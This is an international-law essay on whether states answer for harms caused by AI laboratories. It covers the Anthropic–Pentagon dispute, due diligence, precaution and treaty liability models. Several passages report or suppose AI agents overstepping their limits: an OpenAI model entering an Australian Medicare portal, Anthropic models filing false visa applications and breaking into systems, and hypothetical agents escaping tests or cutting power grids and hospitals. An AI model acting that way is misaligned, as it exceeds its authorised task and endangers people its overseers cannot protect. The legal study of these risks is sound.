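A recent American dispute shows how much independence a laboratory can keep while working for its government. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By Anthropic's account, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department had begun using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, but in September it insisted on having the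 model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The department would not accept the two exceptions. On 4 March 2026, after the dispute became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent notices designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court, and the results so far conflict.

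In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation of Anthropic and held that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she found officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. She saw no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

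On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". On his reading, the company could be a risk because it builds restrictions into the model, whatever its reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law treats a contractor's open and honest enforcement of restrictions as that kind of risk. The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

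Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. Its lawyers argue that the majority has turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to any government contractor. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases. The court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case.

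Neither court was dealing with attribution under international law, but the facts are useful evidence about control. The department, a large customer, wanted two restrictions removed. When Anthropic refused, the department stopped buying and made its contractors stop too. A government with effective control of the laboratory's work could instead have told the engineers to remove the restrictions. The government's case also rested on the fear that Anthropic could change the model against the government's wishes, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the department directed Claude's design.

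If Anthropic's account is right, the department's pressure as a customer did persuade it to drop most of its limits on military use. Other laboratories may drop all of theirs if the appeals court's ruling stands, since they have now seen what can happen to a laboratory that refuses. But a company that accepts every lawful military use only widens what soldiers may do with its model, and soldiers' conduct already counts as the state's. It does not give the state control of its training runs. The dispute is weaker evidence about what might happen in an emergency, or under a law that let the government order a laboratory to build something, because the department invoked neither.

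### Does an autonomous agent break the chain?

Suppose state A's security service runs an AI agent itself. The service tells the agent to map computer networks in state B without changing anything, but the agent shuts down a hospital. A's lawyers argue that the shutdown cannot be an act of A because no official intended it and the agent chose it by itself.

This fails as an argument about intention. Attribution determines whose conduct it was, and none of the four rules requires an intention to cause harm. Intention matters only at the next stage, and only if the obligation A allegedly broke requires it. If B accuses A of genocide, B must prove that A intended to destroy a protected group. If A and B have a treaty in which each simply promises not to interrupt the other's hospital services, B has to prove only that A interrupted them. The same shutdown, if attributable to A, could therefore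 break the treaty without being genocide.

Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in a March 2026 post that the opacity of AI will push international law away from asking what officials intended and towards effects, causation and what they could reasonably have foreseen. A state that deploys a poorly tested cyber agent should then answer for the kinds of failure that such agents are known to produce. His example of a foreseeable risk is Stuxnet, malware that was reportedly meant for particular industrial control systems but spread beyond them. His argument is a good reason to reject surprise as a general excuse, but it cannot remove the intent requirement from obligations that have one, such as the ban on genocide.

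A's lawyers have a better argument about human conduct. A state can act only through human beings, as Milanovic (2020) notes, and if an AI agent chooses its own steps, perhaps no human being has done anything that counts as the state's act. Some scholars dismiss this problem because whatever the armed forces do in their official capacity is the state's conduct, with or without AI. Boutin takes the problem more seriously and argues that some human act or omission must have helped to cause the breach. For many systems, she argues, the relevant conduct is that of someone other than the operator.

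She considers systems by their degree of autonomy. A soldier who uses image recognition as an aid, and can also see the target, makes the decision himself. An air defence system in automatic mode identifies and fires at incoming threats within set limits. Its operator may be able to stop it but have little time or information, so the officials who set the limits and switched it on make the decisive choices. Systems that recommend targets fall in between. The operator's approval supports attribution to the state if he can truly judge the recommendation, but if the system works too fast for that, the decision to adopt the system is the better basis.

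Boutin concedes that the link with human conduct might become too weak for a much more autonomous future system. A lawyer could then treat the AI itself as the state's agent under Article 8. She finds this troubling because it implies that machines can be legal actors, and she would rather keep humans in control. For the systems that armed forces use now, she concludes there is no gap in state responsibility. Her account fits the security service's agent well, because officials chose it, gave it the task and connected it to foreign networks. The shutdown is therefore attributable to A.

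Part of this reasoning also applies to civilian AI. Attribution requires human conduct, and a tax office's or health ministry's decision to use an AI agent can meet that requirement.

With a private laboratory, the same search for a human decision leads to company staff. The soldiers, commanders and ministers Boutin discusses are all state organs, but the people who gave OpenAI's model its task and tools worked for OpenAI, and the model's autonomy does not make them American officials. Some of the obligations she relies on are also specific to war. For example, Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons and methods of warfare would be lawful to use, so it does not cover a company's search for health statistics.

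Boutin's finding that there is no responsibility gap therefore does not extend to research that a laboratory does entirely for itself. She covers private developers instead through the state's own duty to regulate them. A claim against the home state under that duty concerns what its officials failed to do.

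## The duty to prevent harm to other states

A government can break international law by doing too little while a private company endangers another country. Each state must take reasonable care, which lawyers call due diligence, to prevent activities in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. If this duty covers AI, Australia would not have to show that OpenAI acted for the United States, only that American officials failed to do what a careful government would have done.

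### How the duty developed

The International Law Association's *First Report* (2014) traces the duty to the nineteenth century, when governments accepted that they had to take reasonable steps to protect foreigners in their territory. In 1887 the United States Supreme Court applied a similar idea to the counterfeiting of foreign money. Forty years later John Bassett Moore, an American judge on the Permanent Court of International Justice, cited that decision and called it "well settled" that a state must use due diligence to prevent crimes in its territory against another nation or its people. Breaking into a computer is a crime in many countries, so Moore's opinion would help Australia, although a break-in is harder to call a crime when nobody told the agent to do it.

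One early dispute concerned the *Alabama*, a warship that a private shipyard near Liverpool built in 1862 for the Confederate side in the American Civil War. The American minister in London warned the neutral British government, but it acted too late to keep the ship in port. The *Alabama* captured or destroyed dozens of American merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for the losses that the *Alabama* and other Confederate ships had caused. They rejected the defence that British law gave ministers too little power to act, which a government without AI laws might also raise. However, the arbitrators applied rules that the two governments had agreed by treaty, so the award does not directly prove a general duty.

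The United States also brought the *Trail Smelter* case. A Canadian company ran a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, and its sulphur fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. It also imposed controls on the smelter's future operation. The tribunal did not have to decide how careful Canada had been, because Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for proven damage.

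In *Corfu Channel*, the duty to warn depended on what Albania knew. Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946, and Britain put its losses at 44 dead and 42 injured, according to the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949). Although Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, the Court held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5, according to its *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*. In the passage reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), the judges based Albania's duty to warn on considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states, and only the last of these obviously applies to a stolen password.

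The Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines, because a foreign victim can rarely collect direct evidence inside another state's territory. The judges did not presume knowledge merely from Albania's control of the waters, but Albania had also watched the strait closely, and naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying the mines. The Soviet judge, Krylov, objected that a court should not condemn a state on probabilities. *Corfu Channel Case*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that the Court also faulted Albania for failing to look for the minelayers afterwards. In an AI case, the best evidence would probably be on the laboratory's own servers, so an affected state would also need to be allowed to rely on circumstantial evidence.

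In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina challenged Uruguay's authorisation of two mills on the river the countries share. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to inform the countries' joint river commission in time, but that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution. The judgment matters for AI because the Court explained what due diligence involves. A state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance, and supervise private operators as well as public ones. If a planned activity may do significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that its effects are assessed beforehand.

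In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (2025) gave the United Nations General Assembly an advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. It held that the duty to prevent environmental harm protects the climate, and that the standard of diligence there is "stringent". It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only direct damage from one country to another, and not a process to which every country contributes. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court did not decide whether any particular state had breached its obligations. But most of the governments taking part had relied on a general principle of not harming other states, and the Court cited *Corfu Channel* as the case from which it had derived the environmental duty. A lawyer for an affected state would argue that the same principle supports a duty concerning AI.

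### What a claimant must prove

From these cases a claimant can draw four elements:

- a risk of significant harm to another state,
- the home state's knowledge of that risk, or facts from which it should have known,
- its capacity to do something about it, and
- its failure to take reasonable measures.

The International Law Commission considers harm significant if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious. *Duties Owed* (Walton, 2017) describes the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea and which destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers. Losses on that scale would surely count as significant harm, but the copying of a few tables of statistics probably would not.

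What a government must have known depends on which duty the claimant says it neglected. Albania had a duty to warn ships because it knew of particular mines in a particular channel, and it failed to do so. Under *Pulp Mills*, a government must have a risky plant assessed before anybody knows what it will discharge, so it need only know that plants of this kind can pollute a river. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide arises when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. A government can learn of a risk from an AI security institute's test, a developer's incident report or a newspaper.

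How much due diligence requires of a state depends on the state's capacity. The United States can pass laws governing a laboratory in California, inspect it and ask a court to stop a test. A small country that only hosts the rented servers may have neither the experts nor the money to understand what runs on them, so its duty is lighter.

The preventive measures the International Court of Justice mentions are risk assessments, precautions that take account of scientific information and international standards, and notifying and consulting other states. For AI, a government might require laboratories to disconnect test machines from the internet. It might also send inspectors to check compliance and notify another government, such as Australia's, when an AI agent escapes.

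The duty requires a state to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm, not to succeed. Suppose state A regularly inspects its laboratories, but an engineer hides an open network connection from the inspector. An AI agent escapes through it and does great damage in state B. A has not broken the duty if its inspections were reasonable. A state can also break the duty without any damage occurring. Jutta Brunnée, a law professor at Toronto, argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that earlier judgments of the International Court of Justice had left this in doubt and that the Court's 2025 opinion settles it. A state that never assesses a serious risk may therefore be in breach before any harm occurs. Only a claim for compensation requires proof that the failure caused harm.

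The more dangerous an activity is, the more a government must do to prevent it from harming other states. In 1872, the Geneva arbitrators thought that a neutral government's diligence should match the risk to the states at war. The International Court of Justice now considers both the probability and the severity of harm, so even an unlikely disaster may call for strict measures. By this standard, a government should supervise an AI agent that can break into a power station's computers more closely than one that can only write letters.

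The climate opinion leaves open how strict the standard should be for AI. The Court called for stringent diligence on climate because the science "indisputably" established the risk. Not every danger that people fear from AI is as well established, but for unauthorised intrusions by agents, the evidence since July 2026 includes the developers' own admissions.

### Must the harm be physical?

In 2001 the International Law Commission also completed its Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. Under these articles, a state should authorise hazardous activities in advance, have their risks assessed and notify the states likely to be affected. The articles include activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, a description that would fit some AI research. But Article 1 limits them to activities that may cause harm "through their physical consequences".

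The Commission chose these words mainly to exclude economic policy, such as one country's interest rates hurting another country's borrowers. An AI agent is harder to classify than an interest rate or a smelter, because only data leave the laboratory, but the data may stop the pumps at a foreign waterworks. The home state would argue that the Commission had in mind smoke, water or radiation crossing a border. The claimant would answer that losing the water supply is a physical consequence, wherever the command came from. The claimant's case is reasonable for the waterworks but hopeless for the Medicare portal, where the agent damaged nothing physical.

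The Articles on Prevention are not a treaty, and a limit on their scope may not apply to the customary duty. Walton, drawing on the work of the international lawyer Xue Hanqin, takes the broader view that harm to another state can include intangible damage from economic activity, and that the cause must be close to the harm but need not be physically connected with it. Walton was writing about state-sponsored cyber attacks, and mainly about compensation, but her reasoning about the kind of harm would apply equally to an attack by a company's agent.

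### The dispute over cyberspace

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. The group described this as a voluntary norm, and states have disagreed since then about whether due diligence in cyberspace is also a binding legal duty.

The United States told a later group in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to show that due diligence is a general obligation under international law. The United Kingdom said the same year that there was not yet a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace. Israel and New Zealand had expressed similar doubts in 2020. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Japan, among others, do consider due diligence an obligation. The African Union and the European Union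 each adopted a common position to that effect in 2024.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known statement in favour of the duty. In it, a group of experts invited by a NATO-accredited research centre set out how they think international law applies to cyber operations. They concluded that a state must not allow its territory to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Once a state knows, or should know, about such an operation, it must take all feasible measures to end it. But the experts rejected a general duty to take preventive measures before any particular operation is under way. If a court followed the *Manual*, a government would therefore have to help stop an escaped agent, but it might not have to regulate the test from which the agent escaped.

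Australia's own 2021 position would cause it some difficulty. It said that a state "should" take reasonable steps to end an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory if it is aware of the act and can end it. A private company's intrusion is not an internationally wrongful act, because only a state or an international organisation can commit one. Australia would have to argue that the intrusion infringed its rights just as much as if American officials had carried it out, and explain why it had written "should" and not "must".

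The American objection has some weight, because states have rarely accused one another of breaching a duty of diligence in cyberspace, so there is little practice to support a customary rule. But courts do not usually require a new rule for each new technology, and the general principle did not come from a treaty on mines or smelters. The United States may also argue that any such rule does not bind it because it has consistently objected. That argument would be hard to reconcile with its own claims in *Trail Smelter* and the *Alabama* dispute, both of which it won. Australia could argue that the duty exists, but it could not count on a court to accept that argument against the United States.

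### The Medicare intrusion before and after July 2026

Even if a court accepted that the duty covers AI, the case against the United States would still have been weak on 18 June 2026, when OpenAI's model entered the Medicare statistics portal. No published account shows that American officials knew about the intrusion. Anthropic's disclosures and the attack on Hugging Face came later. The State Department had received some of the false visa applications that Anthropic's model filed in May, but officials could hardly have known from a few incomplete forms that an AI agent had sent them.

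Australia could argue that American officials should at least have known the general risk, because laboratories were already testing agents that can break into computers. That would support a claim that the United States ought to have regulated such tests, but not that it ought to have stopped this one, since the agent had an ordinary research question about skin medicines. Nobody has reported any misuse of the credentials, so Australia would also have to rely on the risk of worse harm from similar agents rather than on the loss it suffered.

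By the end of July, American officials could read in the news about the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models. From then on, a careful government would ask the laboratories to search their records for other victims, make them isolate their test machines, and arrange to warn any foreign government whose systems an agent had entered. The news reports do not make the United States retroactively responsible for what happened in June, because a court judges a government by what it knew or should have known at the time.

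OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August but took nearly four weeks to tell Australia. An American rule requiring immediate notice could have prevented most of that delay, so Australia can make a better case about the late warning than about the June intrusion itself. It would still struggle to show that the delay caused any damage, so it could reasonably ask for an assurance that future warnings will come sooner, but not for much money. If American officials had also known in August and kept quiet, which no published evidence suggests, the case would begin to resemble *Corfu Channel*.

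Suppose that in December 2026 another American laboratory's agent, left with an open connection during a test, shuts down an Australian hospital's computers. The United States could no longer call the risk unforeseeable. It could point out that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but disclosure would not stop an agent from reaching a hospital's computers. Australia would ask whether any American official had checked how laboratories connect their test machines. If none had, Australia's claim would be strong on every point except whether the duty exists, which is disputed.

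### A power failure

A laboratory in state A releases an agent that helps factories reduce their electricity bills. Within a day, customers in A are running thousands of copies. Some copies find that they can lower electricity prices by cutting off other users' power. They enter the control system of state B's power grid, most of B loses power for four days, and patients on home ventilators die.

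The harm is significant and physical enough for B to invoke the Articles on Prevention, and B can show that the act affected its rights. Marques notes that several states, including the United States and Australia, judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force mainly by its consequences, which can include severe disruption of critical infrastructure. B would have had a serious complaint if A's army had switched off the grid, but a private company's agent did it, so B's claim depends on what A's officials knew and did.

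If nobody could have foreseen the danger, B probably loses. Suppose A requires developers to test new agents for dangerous abilities, its AI security institute repeats the tests, and neither finds any sign that the agent can enter a grid. A has made a serious effort, and a reasonable effort does not become a breach because many people died.

Suppose instead that the institute's testers watched the agent take control of a model power station a month before the release. They wrote to the energy minister, who put the letter aside because the launch was already scheduled. Because A had actual knowledge of the danger, time to act and the power to delay the release, B has about as strong a case as this area of law allows.

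The case is less certain if A has no institute and its officials never asked for a test. They did not know that this agent could enter a grid, but agents from two other laboratories had entered waterworks abroad that spring. B would argue that A should have known, and that a government cannot avoid responsibility by refusing to investigate. A would reply that the earlier agents came from other companies and entered waterworks, not grids. B has the better argument, since the earlier incidents showed that agents may seek out control systems, and the duty requires more effort from a state when the possible damage is greater.

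A may also learn of the danger only after the release. When B's grid operator calls A on the first evening, A must use whatever means it has left. If the agent runs on the laboratory's servers, A can have it switched off in minutes, and a three-day delay would be hard to defend. If customers have downloaded their own copies, A cannot recall them all, but it can still order the customers it knows about to stop using them, tell B how the agent works and warn other countries. If A did all this, it might meet its duty even if B's power stayed off.

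### Precaution and the right to life

Some lawyers think existing law goes much further. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states must already regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI threatens human survival, but nobody can rule it out.
2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.
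3. This principle is part of general international law and applies outside environmental law.
4. It obliges states to act and does not merely permit them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to life, including those from private companies, and precaution extends this obligation to uncertain threats.
6. The obligation protects people abroad whom activities in the state's territory endanger.

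A government would then have to assess the danger and set up a system to license and supervise AI development. If an AI system killed people, the state would also have to investigate and prosecute those responsible. Druzin and colleagues leave the details of regulation to others. They rely on human rights law partly because courts and committees already hear human rights complaints, whereas a claimant might find no tribunal for a claim based on precaution alone.

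The third premise is too strong. Treaties on the climate, biodiversity, chemicals and food safety include precaution in some form, and several leading scholars think the principle applies beyond the environment. But in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation. In 2006 a panel of the same organisation noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making precaution part of customary law. Druzin and colleagues cite all three decisions, but mostly in footnotes.

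As Brunnée explains on Völkerrechtsblog, the International Court of Justice accepted in its climate opinion that precaution is an integral part of due diligence in preventing environmental harm, so a state that disregards plausible signs of a serious risk fails in its duty. If the general duty to prevent harm covers AI, a court would have good reason to treat plausible signs of danger from AI in the same way. A claimant would then not need to prove that precaution is a separate principle of general law.

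This would still not require developers to prove that their systems are safe before selling them, a requirement Druzin and colleagues would favour. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks sufficient international support, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. On a weaker reading, precaution only helps a government justify regulation it has chosen to adopt, for example against a trading partner's challenge.

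Whether an uncertain risk triggers a state's duty under the right to life depends on the kind of uncertainty. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a police protection case, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of identified people. The risk of extinction from a future AI system would fail that test. Druzin and colleagues prefer the approach of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In a 2019 comment on the right to life, the Committee required states to act against "reasonably foreseeable" threats, even if nobody has yet died. It also endorsed precaution, though in a passage about the environment, climate change and unsustainable development.

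The cases that Druzin and colleagues cite give less support than the comment does. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the Committee considered dangers that rising seas might bring to the Torres Strait Islands in 10 to 15 years. It found violations of other rights but not of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. The European cases on dangerous activities include one about a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where methane exploded and killed 39 people. An expert report had warned the authorities two years earlier, so the danger was much easier to foresee than that of an AI system nobody has built.

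The right to life therefore gives a stronger basis for regulating agents that can enter hospital or power networks than for regulating to prevent extinction. People can foresee how a hospital shutdown would kill, and agents have already entered outside systems without permission. Some of the same measures, such as testing and isolation, might also reduce the risk of extinction, but a court could require them without deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

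In a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state may be responsible for significant damage to people outside its territory if the damage originates in its territory or under its control. The Human Rights Committee takes a similar approach. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate claim by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries, because the applicants were not under those countries' jurisdiction.

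For frontier AI, the American position matters most. The United States has not ratified the American Convention on Human Rights and has long maintained that the International Covenant protects only people who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. Under that reading, the Covenant would not protect a patient in Australia injured by a Californian laboratory's AI agent. The Committee rejects this reading but cannot force the United States to change its position. Druzin and colleagues state that human rights obligations extend to people abroad with more confidence than the law supports, at least for the United States.

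Another opponent, John McGinnis, argues that regulators should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is speculative. Druzin and colleagues reply that waiting may leave no chance to correct a mistake. They also point out that Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution is often used against AI regulation, accepts a large margin of safety when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability. Their reply justifies some spending on prevention, but it does not establish how much research a government should forbid, and a duty to regulate leaves governments considerable freedom to decide that.

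### Regulation through cloud companies

A state that accepts the duty needs a practical way to carry it out. A 2026 proposal, *From Compute to Coercion*, would have states regulate the companies that rent out the computing power developers use to train and run large models. These companies can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access. The state would require them to report certain high-risk activity and, in defined cases, to suspend a customer. The requirements would become stricter with the likely harm, the company's knowledge and its influence over the customer.

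The proposal deliberately covers only AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyber operations and surveillance that put pressure on another state without amounting to a use of force. The cloud companies would have duties only under national law, which the state would adopt to meet its own international duty of due diligence, where one applies. A government that denies that this duty applies in cyberspace could still adopt the scheme voluntarily.

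Identifying the customer would have done little to prevent the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI's identity was already known. Records of an agent's connections to outside networks might have been more useful, because they could have revealed the intrusion before OpenAI reviewed its old tests in August. But a cloud company that sees a connection to an Australian health website cannot easily tell whether the agent is reading a public table or stealing a password. A laboratory that owns its data centre has no outside provider to keep the records, so the government would have to supervise the laboratory directly.

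## Treaties that make states answer for private activities

Under the general duty to prevent harm, if state A took reasonable care, it owes nothing for a blackout in state B, however many people died. For a few dangerous activities, governments have agreed to stricter rules. They accept responsibility for what private companies do, or they promise that victims will receive money even if nobody was careless. Four of these treaty arrangements could serve as models for AI.

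| Activity | Who pays for damage | Does fault matter? | What the state must do in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | The launching state | Not for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, but it does for damage in space | Authorise private activities and keep supervising them |
| Nuclear power | The operator, then its state, then all member states | No | Pass liability laws and make operators insure themselves |
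| Biological and chemical weapons | The duty to stop private weapons work comes with no compensation scheme | A state is in breach if it fails to take the necessary measures | Prohibit and prevent private weapons work |
| Other hazardous activities (principles of 2006, not binding) | The operator, with industry funds and extra money if needed | No | Pass liability laws and require insurance |

### Spaceflight

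The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the clearest exception to the rule that a company's acts are not its government's acts. Under Article VI, a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. The appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise the activities of private bodies. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit. If a company put one there, then on the usual reading of Article VI its government would be responsible for the breach, even if the company had deceived careful inspectors.

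An accident can happen without a breach of the treaty, so Article VII deals with damage separately. The encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages* points out that Article VII does not explicitly require fault or even a wrongful act, and that its relationship to Article VI is unclear. States settled many of the details in the 1972 Liability Convention (*Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object*).

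A launching state is one that launches a space object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. It is absolutely liable for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so it must pay even if it took every precaution. If its object hits another state's satellite in space, it is liable only for fault. One reason for the difference is that satellite owners, unlike people on the ground, have chosen to take part in spaceflight.

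Suppose a private rocket takes off from state A and one of its fuel tanks destroys a farm in state B. A is a launching state because the company used its territory. B can present a claim through diplomatic channels without first suing in A's courts, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If A and state C launched the rocket jointly, B can demand full compensation from either of them.

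If a year of negotiations produces no settlement, either state can request a three-member claims commission. Its award is binding only if both states have agreed to that. Otherwise, they are only required to consider it in good faith.

### Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 broke up over Canada with a nuclear reactor on board. Canada's statement of claim appears in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), from the Japanese space agency JAXA. Canada complained that the Soviet government had not warned it that the satellite was about to come down. The Soviet ambassador said later that day that the reactor was designed to be destroyed completely on re-entry and that any pollution should be insignificant. Canadian search teams found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the fragments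 were radioactive, some lethally.

The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway.

The Liability Convention defines damage as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, so Canada had to show that its clean-up costs fitted this definition. It argued that the debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use, and that it had a duty to limit the harm. It also argued that the intrusion violated its sovereignty, and that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for very dangerous activities.

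No tribunal ruled on these arguments. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed on 2 April 1981 to pay C$3 million in full and final settlement. *After the Fall* notes that the agreement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability. Canada received about half of what it had claimed and about a fifth of what it had spent.

The Cosmos 954 case shows why absolute liability is useful to a victim. Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor carelessly, which would have been very difficult without their records. A state harmed by an AI system would have the same difficulty proving that a laboratory's training methods were careless. Even under absolute liability, Canada waited more than three years for its money. Cosmos 954 was also a state satellite, so the case does not show how a government would react to a claim over a private one.

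### Nuclear power

Under the Paris Convention of 1960, only the company that operates a reactor is liable for a nuclear accident there, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. If a supplier's faulty valve causes a leak, the victims claim from the operator and do not have to find out who was at fault. They generally bring their claims in the country where the accident happened, and victims from other member states have the same rights there as local people.

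Channelling simplifies claims, but a careless supplier may escape liability. Germany and Austria contested the rule during the drafting partly for this reason, according to Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026).

The operator must have insurance or other financial security up to the amount set by national law. Under the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, governments add public money. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) sets out the amounts that have applied since 1 January 2022:

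1. The operator pays at least €700 million, with lower minimums for low-risk installations and transport.
2. The state where the installation stands adds up to €500 million.
3. All the members of the Brussels convention together add up to €300 million.

If an accident causes €1.3 billion of damage and the operator's liability is capped at the minimum, the operator pays €700 million, its state pays €500 million and the member states share the last €100 million. If the damage is €4 billion, the two conventions do not guarantee compensation for the remaining €2.5 billion, though a country may set a higher cap or none. The state must also ensure that victims receive the operator's share if the insurance is unavailable or insufficient.

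The operator's previous minimum was about €6 million. Governments agreed on the increase in 2004 but took almost 18 years to bring it into force, partly because insurers were worried about covering environmental restoration and claims for injuries up to 30 years after an accident. Thirteen of the Paris Convention's 16 member countries also belong to the Brussels convention. In 2021 the Paris members had 105 of the world's 442 operating reactors.

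### Biological and chemical weapons

The weapons treaties are meant to stop an activity altogether. Under Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, each member state must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the development, production or possession of biological weapons in its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. *National Implementation of the Biological Weapons Convention*, from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains that the right measures depend on a country's circumstances and legal system.

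Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each member state to ban people and companies in its territory from doing anything the convention forbids the state itself to do, and to make such acts crimes. The criminal law must also cover the state's own citizens when they are abroad.

If a company in state A produces a banned nerve agent for a militia and A has no law against it, A has breached its treaty promise to prohibit such work, even if no one has been poisoned yet. Another member state therefore need not prove that a customary duty of due diligence exists. But that state would still have to discover the breach, which is hard if a government hides a weapons programme in a civilian laboratory.

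A similar treaty on AI would have to define what it prohibited. An anthrax bomb has no peaceful use, but security companies use AI agents that break into networks to find weaknesses before criminals do. Governments might therefore find it easier to ban certain practices, such as testing these agents on machines with an open internet connection, than to ban the agents themselves.

### The 2006 principles on allocating loss

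In 2006 the International Law Commission adopted principles for hazardous activities that have no treaty of their own. They accompany its 2001 Articles on Prevention and deal with accidents that happen even though the state has done its duty. Principle 4, in the text of the Centre for International Law's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), recommends that each state ensure prompt and adequate compensation for foreign victims. To do this it should

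- make the operator, or another suitable person or body, liable without proof of fault,
- require insurance or another financial guarantee,
- require a national industry fund in appropriate cases, and
- ensure that more money is available if these measures are not enough.

Foreign victims of an accident should have remedies in the state of origin at least as good as those of local victims. They should also have appropriate access to the information they need for a claim, which in an AI case could include the laboratory's records of what its agent did.

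The commentary in the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) explains why the operator is liable first. The Commission found that states accept liability themselves "essentially in the case of outer space activities", and it did not fix the state's share of the cost. It chose non-binding principles because states could accept them without harmonising their legal systems.

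The General Assembly took note of the principles the same year, and the subject was still on its agenda in 2022. State B could cite them when asking State A to pass a liability law, but it could not base a legal claim on them alone. Like the Articles on Prevention, they cover only physical consequences, so whether they apply to AI agents is just as open to dispute.

### From reactors to AI agents

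An AI agent from a laboratory in state A might shut down a hospital network in state B because a testing firm had left an internet connection open. Under a treaty like the Liability Convention, A would owe B compensation even if A's safety office had done everything possible to prevent the accident. If the treaty followed the nuclear model and named the laboratory as the operator, the laboratory's insurer would pay first, and the hospital's patients would not have to prove that the testing firm was careless. A treaty that followed the weapons model would require A to prohibit and prevent unsafe tests, but the patients would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

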